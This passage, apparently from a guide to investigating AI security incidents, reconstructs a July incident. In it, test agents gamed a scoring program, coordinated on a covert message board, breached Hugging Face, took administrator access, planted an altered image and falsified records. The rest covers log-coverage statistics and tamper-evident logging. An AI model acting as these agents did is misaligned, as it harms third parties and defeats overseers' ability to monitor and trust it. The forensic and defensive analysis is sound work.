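OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain, the Modal sandbox or the vulnerabilities that agents had used. This is a sensible way to find an attack quickly, but it can miss the activity that led up to the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI instead searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. This simpler search returned 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set.

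From the larger set, the researchers learned that PHASEONE, a word that appeared often on the board, was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. They had previously taken it for a phase in one of the agents' joint projects.

They could also trace nearly every message to the agent that wrote it, which made them more confident that each name usually belonged to a single agent. Knowing who wrote and read the messages, they worked out the order of events in the agents' joint projects. One project was trying to trick the program that scored the test, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of it. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, which METR also discovered only on the last visit.

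More data may not explain all the new findings, because METR also ran new searches on that visit. It did so after follow-up work turned up material that an earlier search for deception had missed, so some of the evidence may already have been in the smaller set.

### Bias from what investigators select and what they lose

Any percentage calculated from the transcripts depends on how OpenAI chose them. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 700, or 58%, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The share could have been much higher in the first set of transcripts, because OpenAI had picked them for signs of the attack. It was much lower among all the agents in the tests. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands, and if it launched 20,000, the share was 3.5%.

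The agents that used the board also tended to have harder tasks than the rest. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved in its tests. Findings about board users, such as their willingness to break rules, may not apply to agents with easier tasks.

METR estimated that the transcripts in the larger set came from the agents behind nearly all the activity on the main board, but a search for mentions of that board would miss any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. METR also found agents communicating elsewhere, including through outside file-sharing services, though it thinks those channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

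When OpenAI's system reset an agent's container, it erased recent activity from the agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state. METR found that resets came in waves, with two large ones late on 10 July and early on 11 July. Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, so these resets may have erased evidence of how they prepared. The message board filled some of the gaps. After one reset, an agent read messages there under its own name that it did not remember sending.

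Missing fields in a record can lead investigators to misjudge motive. Hugging Face, whose records mostly covered actions, believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. It had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time. The model classified about 60 as mainly wanting information about the scoring, and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not check the classifications in detail and often found the two motives hard to separate, so the counts are imprecise, but they are evidence that the agents were not simply trying to steal answers.

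Investigators can also miss entries that survive. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had AI agents read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. The agents also made ordinary mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time.

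Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines. An investigator without that option might have read only the entries that the filters let through and missed much of the attack.

### Estimating when things happened

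METR's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the steps in between. To estimate those times, METR looked for moments when an agent learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. It then spaced the other steps evenly between those moments. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:50 at step 200, this method would place step 140 at 10:20.

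Some steps take much longer than others. If step 101 was a command that ran for 40 minutes and the next 99 steps took 10 minutes altogether, then step 140 happened at about 10:44, and the estimate would be 24 minutes too early.

METR checked its method by hiding a known time, estimating it from the known times around it and comparing the two. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of errors were under five minutes and the largest was about nine hours.

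These checks probably make the method look more accurate than it is. They could use only steps with known times, and those steps tend to cluster, so most estimates had a known time close by. METR warns that errors could reach hours near the start or end of a run, or where known times are sparse. METR also asked OpenAI for the exact times of ten actions it had estimated this way, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. That is useful outside evidence, but ten is a small sample. If one action in ten had a serious error, a sample of ten would have a 35% chance of including none of those errors (0.9¹⁰).

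The accuracy an investigator needs depends on the question. An error of a few minutes hardly matters in a chart of daily activity, but it can change who appears to have acted first. If each of two estimates may be wrong by up to five minutes, the investigator can be sure of the order only when the estimates are more than ten minutes apart.

METR's times for the main events are close to OpenAI's. METR puts the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 on 11 July and the first command that agents ran there at around 16:00, while OpenAI gives 04:38 and 16:07.

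### Records collected after agents gained administrator access

OpenAI collected METR's copy of the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had twice gained administrator access to the rebuilt Artifactory, on 13 and 19 July. An administrator could probably have edited or deleted messages, so the copy may differ from what agents originally wrote.

METR searched its transcripts for attempts to change messages and found some, but none that succeeded. It also thought that agents had little reason to alter the board, and concluded that a material change was unlikely. However, its transcripts covered only runs that began by 13 July, so it could not check what agents did with their access on 19 July. It is therefore reasonable for METR to say that it "cannot rule it out". Stronger reassurance would require a copy of the board made before 13 July or records from the later period.

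Responders can change evidence too. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They needed to contain the agents quickly, but without a timestamped list of these changes, a later investigator could mistake a responder's action for an intruder's.

OpenAI had taken more care over an earlier version of the board. When it discovered on 5 July that agents had compromised Artifactory, it took the system offline and preserved its storage. METR reports that the replacement erased the earlier messages. Both accounts can be correct, because the new system started empty while the old messages may survive in the preserved storage. An investigator who finds a system's records missing should therefore ask whether anyone kept a copy.

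### Putting the reconstruction together

An investigator begins by merging the sources into one list of events and noting where each entry came from. When entries disagree, the investigator should keep both so that readers know to check the discrepancy. For example, OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July, while METR reports that an agent found two working ones at around 09:40. The agent may have tested two before the others, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

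Noting the source also shows which accounts are independent of each other. METR's and OpenAI's accounts both rely on OpenAI's transcripts, so Hugging Face's server logs are a better check on either account than the other one is.

The investigator then aligns the clocks, starting with time zones. In July, a log in Pacific time is seven hours behind one in UTC. The investigator can find smaller differences by comparing events that appear in both records. Suppose a sandbox and a platform both log the same three file transfers, and the platform's times are later by 74, 75 and 76 seconds. If transfers normally take about a second, the platform's clock is probably about 74 seconds ahead, and the investigator can subtract that from its other entries. If the difference grows steadily over several days, one clock is running faster than the other, and the correction must change with time.

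The next step is to link identities by working out which names in different records refer to the same principal. OpenAI and Hugging Face did this on 20 July using a credential, a hostname and a storage account. Each link needs its own evidence and dates, because a stolen credential may be used by an employee one week and an intruder the next.

Names that agents choose for themselves need particular care. On 13 July, one agent on the message board admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically, but METR counted only 429 signed messages by the end of that day, less than 1% of the total. In most cases, linking a name to an agent therefore requires matching the message with a transcript.

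The investigator should then mark every claim as observed, inferred or unknown. A claim is observed if a trustworthy entry directly records it. It is inferred if it follows from entries plus an assumption, which the investigator should write down. It is unknown if the available records can't settle it.

| Claim about the July incident | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An agent created a folder in Artifactory at 16:01 on 8 July | Observed | OpenAI confirmed it from the server's response |
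| That folder was the board's first message | Inferred | It assumes that the agent meant others to read it |
| Uploads to the two public repositories ended because agents stopped running | Inferred | Many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and the last upload was at 01:38 |
| Agents altered the board on 19 July | Unknown | METR had no transcripts from that day |

The first two rows may explain an apparent conflict between the published timelines. OpenAI dates the board's first entry to 16:01, but METR dates its first message to about 23:00. METR also reports that, seven hours earlier, the agent that started the board had discovered it could create folders and had made several as tests. OpenAI's "first message" may have been one of those tests. If so, the two accounts differ only about what the agent intended.

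Finally, the investigator states which period and systems the search covered. METR's scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all its transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope also excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Without that information, a reader might assume that nothing happened on 19 July because METR didn't mention it.

The stated scope may need to grow as new records turn up. In late July, The Hacker News reported OpenAI's new disclosure that its agents had accessed four accounts on four other services during the incident. A search limited to OpenAI and Hugging Face could not have ruled out access to those services.

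### What "no evidence of access" supports

Investigators often report that they found no evidence of access. The value of this finding depends on how likely access was to leave an entry and how likely the search was to find that entry.

Let *p* be the probability that access occurred, as judged before the search, and let *c* be the probability that the search would find it if it did. Assuming that the search never produces a false alarm, the probability of access after an empty search is

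p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that someone read a particular set of weights.

| Chance that the search would find the access | Probability of access after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 20% | 17% |
| Unknown | Anywhere from 0% to 20% |

If the access records have high coverage, a search that finds no reads of the weights is strong evidence that nobody read them, but with low coverage it is little evidence either way. If coverage is unknown, the investigator can't justify lowering the estimated probability that someone read them by any particular amount, and shouldn't present the result as reassurance.

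The relevant figure is the record's coverage of the kind of access in question. In the example at the start of this section, the record covered 95% of all events but 60% of unusual ones. Using the 95% figure would make an unusual read seem about seven times less likely than it was.

Repeated access is easier to detect if entries go missing independently. A thief who reads the weights three times, with a 60% chance of being recorded each time, has about a 6% chance of leaving no entry (0.4³). But if logging was off on the machine the thief used, all three reads would go unrecorded. An investigator who multiplies the probabilities needs to know that the logging failures had separate causes.

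Hugging Face reported in its first notice that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or applications, and that its published software packages were "verified clean". The weight of the first finding depends on how likely tampering was to leave traces and how thoroughly Hugging Face had searched for them. The second suggests that staff had examined the packages themselves, which could reveal a change even if it wasn't in the log. The notice doesn't describe that check, so a reader can't judge how thorough it was.

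Finding no unauthorised package also doesn't rule out write access, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI later reported that agents had modified a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change to its code. The proposal was closed without reaching a release. The earlier finding about the packages was therefore consistent with agents having reached the code.

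OpenAI's own report has a similar finding. Agents had planted an altered software image in Artifactory under a trusted name, and OpenAI found no evidence that another workload had downloaded or run it. OpenAI does not specify in the report how completely its logs recorded such downloads. The statement therefore describes what investigators found, but outsiders can't use it to estimate the probability that no other workload downloaded or ran the image.

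A better report gives readers the information they need to weigh the result. For a theft inquiry at a hypothetical developer, it might read:

> We searched the release bucket's storage log for reads between 1 and 31 March by any account except the inference service. We found none. In tests during that month, the log recorded 98 of 100 such reads. We had no read log for the checkpoint bucket, so we do not know whether anyone read the weights there.

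If the developer had never tested the log, the investigator would have to state in the third sentence that the log's coverage was unknown. The investigator could still report that the log had no matching entries, but could not conclude that access to the release bucket was unlikely.

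## Estimating how much access went unrecorded

An investigator can sometimes estimate a log's coverage even if nobody measured it at the time. The most direct way is to pick events at random from a different record and look for each one in the log. If 90 out of 100 are there, the log probably covers about 90% of the events in the other record.

### Tracing a sample from one record into another

METR used this method when it investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It had a copy of the agents' message board and a set of their transcripts, and needed to know how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered. It sampled messages from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that posted each one.

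In early August, METR had about 285 transcripts. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the writers of only 3 of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of 6 of the same 15. OpenAI then took 2,000 messages at random, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and found the writers of 25% of those.

After OpenAI had supplied the larger set of about 1,300 transcripts, METR drew a new sample of 100 messages on any subject. It traced 93 to an exact action and 6 more to an agent but not an action. It could trace the last one to neither. (The counts in its table add up to 101, so one of them is probably off by one.)

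| Transcripts | Search | Traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | METR, attack messages | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4–48% |
| About 285 | OpenAI, same messages | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
| About 285 | OpenAI, larger sample | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20–30% |
| About 1,300 | METR, to an action | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86–97% |
| About 1,300 | METR, to at least an agent | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6–99.97% |

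The intervals come from the standard exact method for proportions. The lower limit is the coverage at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have had only a 2.5% chance. For 99 of 100, that means finding the coverage *c* for which

c¹⁰⁰ + 100c⁹⁹(1 − c) = 0.025,

which gives *c* ≈ 0.946. The upper limit works the same way in the other direction.

METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. That is a fair reading of 99 out of 100, but a sample of this size can't quite rule out a figure just below 95%. METR estimated that the transcripts contained a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90%, because many were missing some of their agent's actions.

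As a check, METR used the timing of container resets to estimate that resets had erased 3–4% of these agents' activity on the board. It considered this consistent with the sample, where 2 of the 100 messages came from a period that a reset had erased. But the 95% confidence interval for 2 of 100 is 0.2–7%, so the sample is also consistent with many other figures.

The jump from 3 to 6 shows another source of error. A message can go untraced because its transcript is missing or because the search overlooked it, so

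share traced = coverage × share of present messages that the search finds.

If a search finds five of every six messages present, a result of 25% implies coverage of 30%. OpenAI estimated coverage at roughly 30% and attributed part of the shortfall to failed searches. An investigator can measure how often the search succeeds by adding messages whose writers are already known and counting how many it finds.

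The sample also could not include agents that posted nothing on the board, messages that agents sent through other channels, or the roughly 6,000 files on the board. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory, and METR thought this plausible but did not check it carefully.

Finally, the share of messages covered by transcripts can differ from the share of agents covered. If 1,000 agents wrote 60 messages each and another 200 wrote 15 each, transcripts from the first group alone would cover 95% of the messages but only 83% of the agents. An investigator would have to sample names from the board, rather than messages, to find out how many agents are missing from the transcripts.

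### Estimating from the overlap between two lists

Tracing compares one record with another, so it can't count events that are missing from both. Capture-recapture is meant to estimate those as well. The name comes from ecology, where researchers catch some fish, mark them, release them and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Consider a badge log and a list of people whom investigators identified on camera at the same door. Let *N* be the unknown number of entries through the door, *n₁* the number on the badge list, *n₂* the number on the camera list and *m* the number on both. If the badge reader was equally likely to record an entry whether or not the camera did, then it recorded the same share of the camera's entries as of all entries:

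m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

With 180 entries on the badge list, 150 on the camera list and 135 on both, the estimate is

N = 180 × 150 / 135 = 200.

The two lists together contain 180 + 150 − 135 = 195 different entries, which leaves 5 of the 200 on neither. Each list's coverage gives the same figure. The badge list has 135 of the camera's 150 entries, or 90%, and the camera list has 135 of the badge reader's 180, or 75%. The chance that an entry is on neither list is therefore 10% × 25% = 2.5%, and 2.5% of 200 is 5.

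This formula tends to give too high an answer when the overlap is small, and no answer at all when there is none. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

Chapman's formula also gives about 200 here (181 × 151 / 136 − 1). But for two lists of 20 entries with only 2 in common, it gives 146, while the simple formula gives 200.

The usual variance formula for Chapman's estimate is

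(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)],

which comes to about 7.3 in this example. Its square root, the standard error, is 2.7, so an approximate 95% interval is 200 ± 5. The total can't be lower than the 195 entries already on the lists, so the range is 195 to 205.

If another 20 people came in through a loading door with neither a badge reader nor a camera, the true total would be 220, but the lists would not change. The estimate would still be 200, with an interval of 195 to 205. Ten months of similar data would make the problem worse, because the interval would become narrower, relative to the total, around an estimate that was still too low.

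### When the assumptions fail

Zander, Andrew and Armitage (2017) applied the method to internet addresses in *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation*. They name four common assumptions: every case has the same identifier on each list, the lists cover the same population, every case has the same chance of appearing, and appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on another. They could rely on the first because an internet address looks the same in any log. Door entries are harder to match across lists because somebody has to connect a badge number and a time with a face.

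Missed matches inflate the estimate, and false matches lower it. If investigators fail to recognise 9 of the 135 entries that are on both lists, *m* falls to 126 and the estimate rises to 214.

The lists also have to cover the same doors and dates, which statisticians call a closed population. If the badge list runs from 1 to 31 March and the camera list from 8 March to 7 April, entries from the first week of the badge list and the last week of the camera list can't match anything on the other list. This reduces the overlap even if both systems recorded every entry, so the formula overestimates the total for March.

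The estimate is usually too low when some entries are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose staff make 100 entries and contractors make another 100. Each of the two systems has a 90% chance of recording a staff entry and a 50% chance of recording a contractor entry, independently of the other system.

| Group | Entries | Badge list | Camera list | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
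| Staff | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 |
| Contractors | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Together | 200 | 140 | 140 | 106 | 185 |

The estimate is correct for each group but 15 too low when the groups are combined. Entries on the badge list are more likely to be by staff, and so more likely to be on the camera list too, which makes the two lists look dependent. Estimating each group separately solves the problem if investigators know which groups matter and can tell who belongs to each.

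Lists can also depend on each other directly. A power cut that stops the badge reader may also stop the camera, and a person who avoids one may avoid the other. In both cases, the lists overlap more than independent lists would, so the estimate is too low. If guards switch on the camera only when the badge reader fails, the lists overlap less and the estimate is too high.

An investigator can avoid much of this by designing one of the lists. The formula still works when the badge reader misses some people more than others, as long as every entry has the same chance of being recorded on the second list. For example, an investigator could have staff count everyone who enters by any door during randomly chosen hours. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, point out that many methods from ecology depend on this kind of experimental control, which researchers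 lack when they have to use lists that other organisations compiled for their own purposes. A company usually can't create such a list for a past period unless it still has footage of every door.

### Three or more lists

A third list lets investigators estimate how much two others depend on each other. For example, investigators with a badge list, a camera list and a list of logins from inside the building can sort the entries by which lists they are on.

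| On these lists | With a login | Without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Badge and camera | 80 | 60 |
| Badge only | 20 | 30 |
| Camera only | 10 | 15 |
| Neither | 10 | Unknown |

The badge and camera lists alone give an estimate of 190 × 165 / 140 ≈ 224 entries. That must be too low, because the three lists together already contain 225.

Among entries with a login, investigators can see all four combinations. The odds that an entry is on camera are 80 to 20 if it is also on the badge list and 10 to 10 if it isn't. The first odds are four times the second, so the odds ratio is 4, whereas for independent lists it would be 1. If the same ratio holds for entries without a login, the unknown number *x* satisfies

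(60 × x) / (30 × 15) = 4, so x = 30,

and the total is 255.

This calculation is a simple case of a log-linear model, which expresses the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms: one for each list, and one for each pair or larger group of lists that depend on each other. With three lists there are seven counts and eight possible terms, so one term must be fixed, and researchers normally set the term for all the lists together to zero. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain that for three lists this is equivalent to assuming, as above, that the odds ratio is the same with and without a login. For four lists, it means assuming that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, which is very hard to judge from knowledge of the building.

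The counts can't show whether the assumption is true. If the odds ratio without a login were 2, there would be 15 unseen entries, and if it were 8, there would be 60. The counts in the table would be the same in both cases.

Researchers also tend to drop some of the terms for pairs, because a model with fewer terms gives a narrower interval. According to *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies* (2023), epidemiologists usually fit every possible model and choose the one with the lowest AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms. This can show which model best describes the entries on the lists, but not which one correctly estimates the access that no list recorded.

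### The dispute over hidden populations

Statisticians have argued about whether such estimates are justified for nearly two centuries. Binette and Steorts recount that the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet gave up a similar method for taking a census after de Keverberg questioned its assumptions. In 1999, Richard Cormack wrote that many medical studies gave estimates "not scientifically justified by the underlying data". Statisticians had much the same argument in 2019 over estimates of modern slavery.

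Modern slavery is a useful comparison because its victims, like unrecorded intruders, are often deliberately hidden. The British government estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in the UK in 2013, based on lists from the police, charities and other organisations that together named 2,744. Bernard Silverman, who produced the estimate, re-examined it in *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019). He found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that other ways of choosing a model might select one of those.

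Binette and Steorts found that the result was also sensitive to how strong the evidence had to be before the software added a link between two lists. The interval was 10,000 to 15,000 at one published setting and 10,000 to 30,000 at a very slightly stricter one.

They also tested the methods on cases where the true number was known. For example, 94 people were on the local authorities' list, and 40 of them were also on at least one other list. The researchers tried to estimate the 94 from those 40 people and how the other lists overlapped. In 11 such tests, using data from three countries, the four methods' estimates were typically 16–41% too low, leaving out one test with no overlaps. Their 95% intervals contained the true number between 60% and 90% of the time, depending on the method.

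Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging because most estimates were reasonably close. But everyone in the tests was known to at least one organisation. The researchers acknowledge that the method may do worse for people unknown to any organisation, whose number it is meant to estimate.

They also derive a formula for the error. As the population grows, the relative error of a model that wrongly leaves out the interaction among all the lists approaches

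p₀ × (e^γ − 1),

where *p₀* is the share of cases on no list and *e^γ* is the factor by which the model gets the number of unseen cases wrong. In the loading-door example, 25 of 220 entries are on neither list and the estimate has 5 of them, so the error is (25/220) × (5/25 − 1), or about −9%. An underestimate can never be larger than *p₀*. If other evidence shows that all the lists together miss at most 2% of entries, even a badly wrong model will put the total no more than 2% too low. A developer may therefore gain more from adding a camera than from a better model.

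Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues take the stricter view that researchers should give no estimate unless they can justify an assumption linking the unseen cases to the seen ones, based on what they know about how the lists came about. They point out that all these methods need such an assumption and that no amount of data from the lists can test it. *drpop* (2021), a paper on software for these estimates, likewise explains that the total can't be identified without assuming some lack of dependence among the lists.

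Their own example uses four lists that together contain 4,400 civilians killed in the Kosovo war. The estimated total is 9,691 if two of the lists were independent of each other, and 16,941 if there was no interaction among all four lists. The researchers prefer the first assumption because the organisations behind those two lists had interviewed refugees in similar places and made no effort to include or exclude each other's witnesses. An investigator could make a similar case that two access records are independent, for example by showing that they run on separate power and networks and that different people maintain them.

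Supporters of the method can reply that counting only the listed entries assumes there were no others, which is usually a worse assumption. That seems right when entries go missing for ordinary reasons, such as a misread badge or a dirty camera lens. It is much less persuasive when somebody is trying to stay off every list, because that person's entries are less likely to be recorded than the ones the estimate is based on.

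### Settling for a lower bound

An investigator who doesn't trust an estimate of the total may still be able to say that it is at least a certain size. The statistician Anne Chao devised a widely used lower bound for records in which the same person or account can appear several times. As *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) gives it, the formula is

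N = n + f₁² / (2f₂),

where *n* is the number of different people seen, *f₁* the number seen exactly once and *f₂* the number seen exactly twice.

For instance, a security team might check a camera at random times during a month to find out how many people use a laboratory's side door. It identifies 120 people, 40 of them once and 25 twice. The bound is

120 + 40² / (2 × 25) = 152,

so at least 32 people probably used the door without being on camera during a check.

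The reasoning is that people seen only once resemble people never seen. Suppose each person appears on camera at an average rate *λ*, which varies from person to person, and the number of sightings follows a Poisson distribution. On average, *f₀* (the number never seen), *f₁* and 2*f₂* are proportional to the averages of e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ) across everyone. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the square of the middle average is no larger than the product of the other two, so f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, and *f₀* is at least f₁² / (2f₂). The two sides are equal only if everyone has the same rate.

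The true number can be far higher than the bound when some people gain access much more often than others. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) warns that the formula severely underestimates the total in such populations because it uses so little of the data. *A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches* (2009) reports that Chao suggested treating the bound as an estimate when few cases appear more than twice. Doing so with access records would be risky, since a thief may gain access far less often than staff do.

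Identification errors can also push the estimate above the true number, so that it is no longer a lower bound. If the team mistakes ten blurred faces for new people, *n* rises to 130 and *f₁* to 50. The formula then gives 180 instead of 152, so ten errors add 28 people to the estimate.

Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) show in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* that estimates of a total can have very large errors if many cases have almost no chance of appearing on any list. They suggest estimating only the number of cases whose chance of appearing is above some threshold, such as 10%.

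Their mathematics shows how much this helps. Take 1,000 cases that are all above the threshold, and suppose that investigators somehow know the chance of appearing for each case they have seen. With a threshold of 10%, the typical error is at most

√(1,000 × (1/0.1 − 1)) ≈ 95.

With a threshold of 1%, the limit is about 315, and with no threshold there is no limit. Real investigators have to estimate the chances too, so their errors will be larger. They should tell readers that the figure leaves out anyone below the threshold.

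### Estimating the number of internet addresses in use

The largest application of these methods to computer records is probably a count of internet addresses by Zander and colleagues. They combined nine sources, including visitors to websites, Netflix customers, suspected spammers and replies to test messages sent across the whole internet. The sources contained 842 million used addresses by the end of 2014. The researchers estimated from the overlaps that the true number was about 1.2 billion.

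The estimate was meant to cover only addresses that could have appeared in at least one of the sources. This excludes, for example, a printer behind a firewall that neither contacts the outside world nor answers test messages. The badge and camera estimate has the same limit, as it could not include the loading door.

Zander and colleagues checked their method on seven networks whose operators knew roughly how many addresses were in use. The estimates were up to ten times closer to the operators' figures than a simple count of the addresses in the nine sources was. This is good evidence that a careful estimate can improve on a simple count when most missing cases are missing by chance. That was probably true here, because few of the people using those addresses would have been trying to avoid all nine sources.

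Netflix could not hand over its customers' addresses, so the researchers used encryption to compare the lists privately. Each party encrypts its own list with a secret key and passes it to the other, which encrypts it again. The order of the two encryptions does not affect the result, so an address on both lists ends up as the same code. The parties can then count the matching codes without reading each other's addresses.

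An AI developer and a cloud company could compare lists of accounts or request identifiers in the same way. The method would not work directly for door entries if the two records gave slightly different times, because 10:00:01 and 10:00:02 would produce unrelated codes.

### Planting test events

All these methods start from events that have already happened. If the system is still running, an investigator can also measure a log's coverage with the planted tests that can reveal gaps in it, by comparing the number of test events planted with the number the log recorded.

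Suppose a team makes 300 test reads of a weights file and the log records every one. If the log really lost 1% of such reads, the chance of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the log loses less than about 1% of similar reads. More generally, when no tests go missing, the upper limit on the share lost is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

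| Tests | Highest plausible loss if none go missing | Highest plausible loss if one goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

These are one-sided limits, which suit a team that only wants to know how bad the loss could be. The two-sided intervals used earlier are slightly wider. If 98 of 100 test reads appear in the log, as in the hypothetical theft inquiry above, the two-sided interval for coverage is 93–99.8%.

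The tests have to resemble the events of interest, so they should be spread across machines, times of day and types of account. Logging faults often affect a whole machine, so a team that makes ten reads on each of 30 machines and finds all 300 in the log has tested only 30 machines. Up to 9.5% of all the machines could still be recording no reads. The tests should also go through the same programs as ordinary reads and carry no label that could make the system handle them differently.

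Planted events can also test the investigators. If the log records all 300 planted reads but the person or AI agent searching it finds only 240, a real read has about an 80% chance of being found. An investigator who reports "no evidence of access" needs to know the chance that a read would be both logged and found, not just the chance that it would be logged.

The 1% limit applies only to reads that resemble the tests, so it does not cover a thief who looks for a route that leaves no log entry. If 300 tests all read the release bucket, they provide no information about whether the log would record a thief restoring a backup to a new machine. Even with tests on every known route, the average share of reads missing from the log could be 1% because one rarely used route records nothing, and a thief who found that route would go unrecorded every time.

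A developer can ask a skilled team to steal test files without leaving an entry in the access log. If the log records all ten of the team's attempts, the upper limit on the share of similar attempts that would go unrecorded is 26%. Similar attempts are those made by people with the same skill, time and knowledge of the system. Another team might find a way past the log on its first day. The exercise is therefore better at finding gaps than at measuring the chance that a real thief would be recorded.

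### Choosing a method and reporting the result

The choice of method for estimating unrecorded access depends mainly on what other evidence exists and whether the system still runs as it did at the time in question.

| What the investigator has | Method | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Another record with nearly all the events of interest | Trace a random sample into the log | The share found, with an interval |
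| A running system | Plant test events | An upper limit on the loss of similar events |
| Two lists, at least one of which gives every event an equal chance | Two-list capture-recapture | An estimate, with an interval |
| Three or more lists, and good reason to believe some are independent | A log-linear model | A range covering every plausible assumption |
| Repeated sightings of the same people or accounts | Chao's formula | "At least" a number |
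| A route that no record covers | None | The name of the route, and no figure |

When there is a choice of methods, planting test events or tracing is usually better, because both depend less on assumptions that nobody can check. The results of planting, like an inventory of access paths, apply only to the system as it was on the date of the test.

An interval from a capture-recapture formula accounts only for chance variation and assumes the model is right. To show how much the model matters, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recalculated their Kosovo estimate for different degrees of dependence between the two lists. The estimate rose from 9,691 with no dependence to 12,942 with the strongest dependence they considered.

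The same can be done for the badge and camera lists with a single line of arithmetic. There are 45 entries on the badge list only, 15 on the camera list only and 135 on both, so the number on neither is

odds ratio × 45 × 15 / 135 = odds ratio × 5.

An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent, and the total is 200. If investigators think the ratio could be as high as 4, the total could be as high as 215, before allowing for chance. They should give a reason for choosing 4, such as a similar figure from a previous test of the same systems.

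A report on that door could then give 195 as the number of entries the investigators counted and 195 to 215 as a reasonable range for the total, noting that chance could take the total somewhat higher. It should include, separately, the facts that the loading door had no badge reader or camera and that nobody knows how many people came in that way.

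## Making missing and altered entries detectable

A developer still designing its records can spare later investigators much of this estimation by making entries harder to lose and arranging the log so that a deletion or an edit leaves a trace. The simplest measure is to grant access only after storing an entry for it.

### Recording before granting access

When an engineer requests a weights file, the storage system writes a log entry with her credential, the file and the time. It sends the file only once the entry is safe from a crash. If the system fails after saving the entry but before sending the file, the log has an entry for a read that didn't happen, which is a much smaller problem than a read without an entry.

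The first entry can't include the outcome, so the system writes a second entry when the transfer ends, recording the amount copied. If the second entry is missing, an investigator knows that data may have been read, but not how much was copied.

An operating system usually reports a new entry as written while it is still in memory, where a power cut can erase it. A program can prevent this loss with a sync, which forces the entry onto the disk but takes time. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured this delay with a prototype that checks AI requests against a policy and gives the caller a signed receipt stating whether the entry had reached the disk.

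| When the prototype answers | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Without writing an entry | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| After passing the entry to the operating system | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| After syncing the entry to disk | 16 ms | About 242 |

These figures come from one computer running four threads. Adding threads did not increase throughput, because the prototype writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. With eight threads, it still handled about 243 synced requests per second, and the median delay doubled to 32 ms.

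This delay hardly matters for reads of model weights. A server that loads a model from 200 files would wait less than a second in total. A busy API can receive far more than 242 requests per second, but its developer can sync many log entries together and hold each answer until its entry is on disk.

Entries can also disappear without a crash when several programs write to one log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a ledger of the commands that AI agents ran. The ledger was complete when programs wrote to it in turn, but when they wrote simultaneously it lost 9.66% of entries with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Letting only one program write at a time and syncing each entry prevented any loss in every test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

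Jing also found that software reading the ledger silently skipped garbled lines, so a separate check has to count them.

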